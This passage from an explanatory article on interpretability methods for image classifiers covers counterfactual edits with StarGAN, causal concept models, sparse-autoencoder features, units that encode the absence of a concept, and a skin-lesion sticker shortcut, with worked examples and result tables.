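The two methods agree on the direction for noses. A TCAV score near 1 for adding arched eyebrows is also compatible with few changed decisions, because the sensitivities could all be positive but small. The results for removing arched eyebrows are harder to reconcile, because TCAV implies that removing them lowers the output for "attractive" in about 99% of cases, but the edit changed the decision to "attractive" for 21% of the young men.

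Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector for arched eyebrows includes concepts that often occur with them. The edit could be responsible instead. StarGAN redraws the whole face according to a list of yes-or-no attributes, one of which is "young". A person who only just counts as young may look distinctly younger after the edit, even if only the eyebrow attribute is changed. As Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge, this unintended change could move the image across the threshold. One could check this by having StarGAN redraw each face with its attributes unchanged and using the result as the baseline.

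#### Partial edits

Yes-or-no edits can also miss an effect. In the earlier example, the zebra logit was the square of the "grassy" score, so both lush grass and bare ground counted towards "zebra". Changing the score from −2 to 2 leaves the logit at 4, so an experiment that compared only these two scores would find no effect. Intermediate edits would show that the logit falls to 0 halfway. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses gradual interventions to explain individual predictions. Measuring gradients along the way also shows where a prediction responds most.

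#### Concepts that affect each other

Some concepts can't realistically change alone. If people in a photograph were older, they would be more likely to have grey hair and glasses. Bjøru and colleagues therefore add a causal model of the concepts, in which changing one can change others.

When StarGAN made a young woman in one photograph look older without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her as young. With grey hair, glasses or both, it labelled her as old. The probability that it would label her as old if she were old therefore depends on how likely she would then be to have grey hair or glasses. The paper's model puts this probability at 0.121, while a calculation that treats the concepts as independent gives 0. Adding make-up to young women whom the attractiveness classifier had labelled as unattractive changed 41% of its decisions, compared with 35% if make-up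 had no effect on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

Each version has a drawback. Goyal and colleagues keep the other concepts fixed, which is better for finding out whether a classifier responds to make-up itself, but the result depends on the list of concepts. If the list contained every visible sign of age, changing "young" while holding all of them fixed would leave the picture unchanged, and age would seem to have no effect. The total effect doesn't have this problem, but measuring it requires knowing how the concepts affect each other in the world.

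That knowledge is uncertain. In these examples, the researchers used a language model to help choose the direction of the causal arrows, and they treated age and gender as independent although the two are correlated in CelebA. Even with the arrows fixed, the data were compatible with any value from 0.401 to 0.442 for make-up. This range is narrow, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that it can extend from 0 to 1 for rare combinations.

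### What makes a score rise

The experiments so far mostly measured the output. Changing the image can also show what a concept score responds to, which may not be where the score is highest. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied sparse-autoencoder entries in a CLIP vision transformer. One entry, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but its activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image, together with a frowning face. This can happen because attention passes information between patches.

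To find the patches that drive an activation, Han and colleagues traced it back to the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. To test the result, they started with a blank image and inserted patches from the photograph, the most relevant first. The activation recovered faster than when they inserted the most active patches first. Mostly blank images are very unlike the photographs that CLIP learned from, but this affected both rankings, so the comparison is fairly sound.

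The researchers also inspected 100 entries in each layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% were most active at a different position from the patches that activated them. Such entries were rare before layer 9, and all of the early cases were active only at the whole-image token. The counts depend on the researchers' judgement, but one would expect an increase in later layers as attention mixes information across the image.

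The finding doesn't change the size of a class shift, but it can change how we interpret it. Someone who named the "Despair" entry after its most active patches might call it "floor", and a class with many pictures of pills would then seem to be associated with floors. The finding also affects methods such as *ConceptScope*, which mask the active areas to test whether a concept matters. For an entry like "Despair", the mask would cover the floor and leave the pills visible.

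#### Turning altered activations back into pictures

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, work in the opposite direction. They change an entry in the network and use a decoder, trained to rebuild images from patch activations, to draw the result. For a patch with activations h, the new activations are

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

where z_k is the patch's score on entry k, w_k is the entry's concept vector and γ sets the new strength. A γ of 0 removes the entry's contribution and a γ of 2 doubles it. Everything else in h stays the same, including what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

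Changing the image helps to separate concepts that occur in the same pictures. The top-scoring images for one entry showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many were also in flight or had their tails spread. Increasing the entry turned the tail white without changing the pose, so "white tail" seems a better name than "flying".

Gu and colleagues then tested how well these altered pictures explain an entry. They asked a language model which of two similar new photographs would activate the entry more, so guessing would be right half the time. On one set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing only high-scoring examples, 73.0% after also seeing low-scoring ones and 74.8% after seeing the altered pictures as well. Adding the altered pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of data set and network, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Ordinary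 low-scoring photographs helped considerably more.

The altered pictures also don't always contain the intended change. The entry's activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The figure was 87.0% for entries at the whole-image token, which the researchers changed by adjusting many patch entries together. The decoder may also introduce errors, because it learned from photographs in which concepts occur together. If stripes and grass often appear together in those photographs, the decoder might add grass when someone increases stripes.

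### Units that respond to absence

All of these methods are used to find something in the image that raises a score or an output. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that matter because they are missing. It defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. The same definition applies to a direction v, with v · h in place of the unit's activation.

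Such a unit can easily form in a network. It needs a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation, such as a constant or a different concept. For example, a unit with positive input from the features of one dog breed and negative input from those of a similar breed is most active when the first breed's features are present and the second's are absent.

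Hesse and colleagues tested this in the last layer before the classifier. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch came from one of the image regions that activated the unit least, from one that activated it most, or from a random image region:

| Inserted patch | Mean activation, VGG19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
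| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches lowered the activation by only about a tenth, whereas the least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. This addresses the objection that any pasted patch makes a picture unusual. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50.

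So almost every unit has patterns that suppress it. This finding is limited, because the researchers chose the patches for their low activation, and a unit with many negative weights will nearly always have some such pattern. The patterns don't have to form a concept that a person could name, and suppressing a unit need not change the prediction. In the examples that Hesse and colleagues show, however, the patterns made sense. For instance, features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed one unit important for the class "Border collie".

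#### The sign of a class shift

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when the picture shows an animal with a plain brown coat and 1 otherwise. Such coats appear in 2% of the zebra images and 30% of the others, which include many horses and antelopes. The unit's mean activation is therefore 0.98 for zebras and 0.70 for the other images, a class shift of +0.28. But nothing in the zebra images raises the activation, which would also be 1 for a photograph of an empty kitchen. Painting over the stripes in white wouldn't lower it, even though a person who looked at the unit's most active zebra images might call it "striped".

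A perfect "brown coat" score would have a class shift of −0.28 on the same images. If the zebra logit rises by 2 when the unit is active, its sensitivity to "brown coat" is −2. The concept then adds (−0.28) × (−2) = 0.56 to the difference in mean logits between zebras and other images. A concept with a negative class shift can therefore help the network recognise the class, but a list of the concepts with the highest average scores would omit it. Interpreting the sign of the shift also requires knowing the sign of the sensitivity.

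The choice of edit matters for the same reason. Zebra photographs rarely contain a brown coat to remove, so a method that only removes concepts, like that of Russo and colleagues, would miss its effect. CaCE can detect it because it compares two versions of every image, one with the concept and one without.

#### A shortcut that survives in the other class

Hesse and colleagues also show that this can matter in practice. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using pictures in which every benign lesion had a colourful sticker next to it and no malignant one did. They tried two ways of preventing the networks from using the sticker. One penalised any influence of the sticker on the benign output. The other also penalised its influence on the malignant output for the same pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures without stickers and on pictures where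 the malignant lesions had the stickers instead:

| Training | Accuracy without stickers | Accuracy with stickers swapped | Malignant lesions with a sticker classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign output | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 81% | 59% | 43% |

On images without stickers, the network with a penalty on only the benign output seems to have mostly stopped relying on them. Moving the stickers to the malignant lesions shows that it still used a missing sticker as evidence of malignancy. The decision depends on the difference between the two logits, so the sticker can still influence it by lowering the malignant logit, even if it no longer raises the benign one.

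The penalty on both outputs does not seem to remove the bias. Accuracy was 81% without stickers but still 22 percentage points lower on the swapped pictures, and the network misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions that had a sticker. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty does remove the bias, because the 81% equals the accuracy of a network trained on pictures without stickers.
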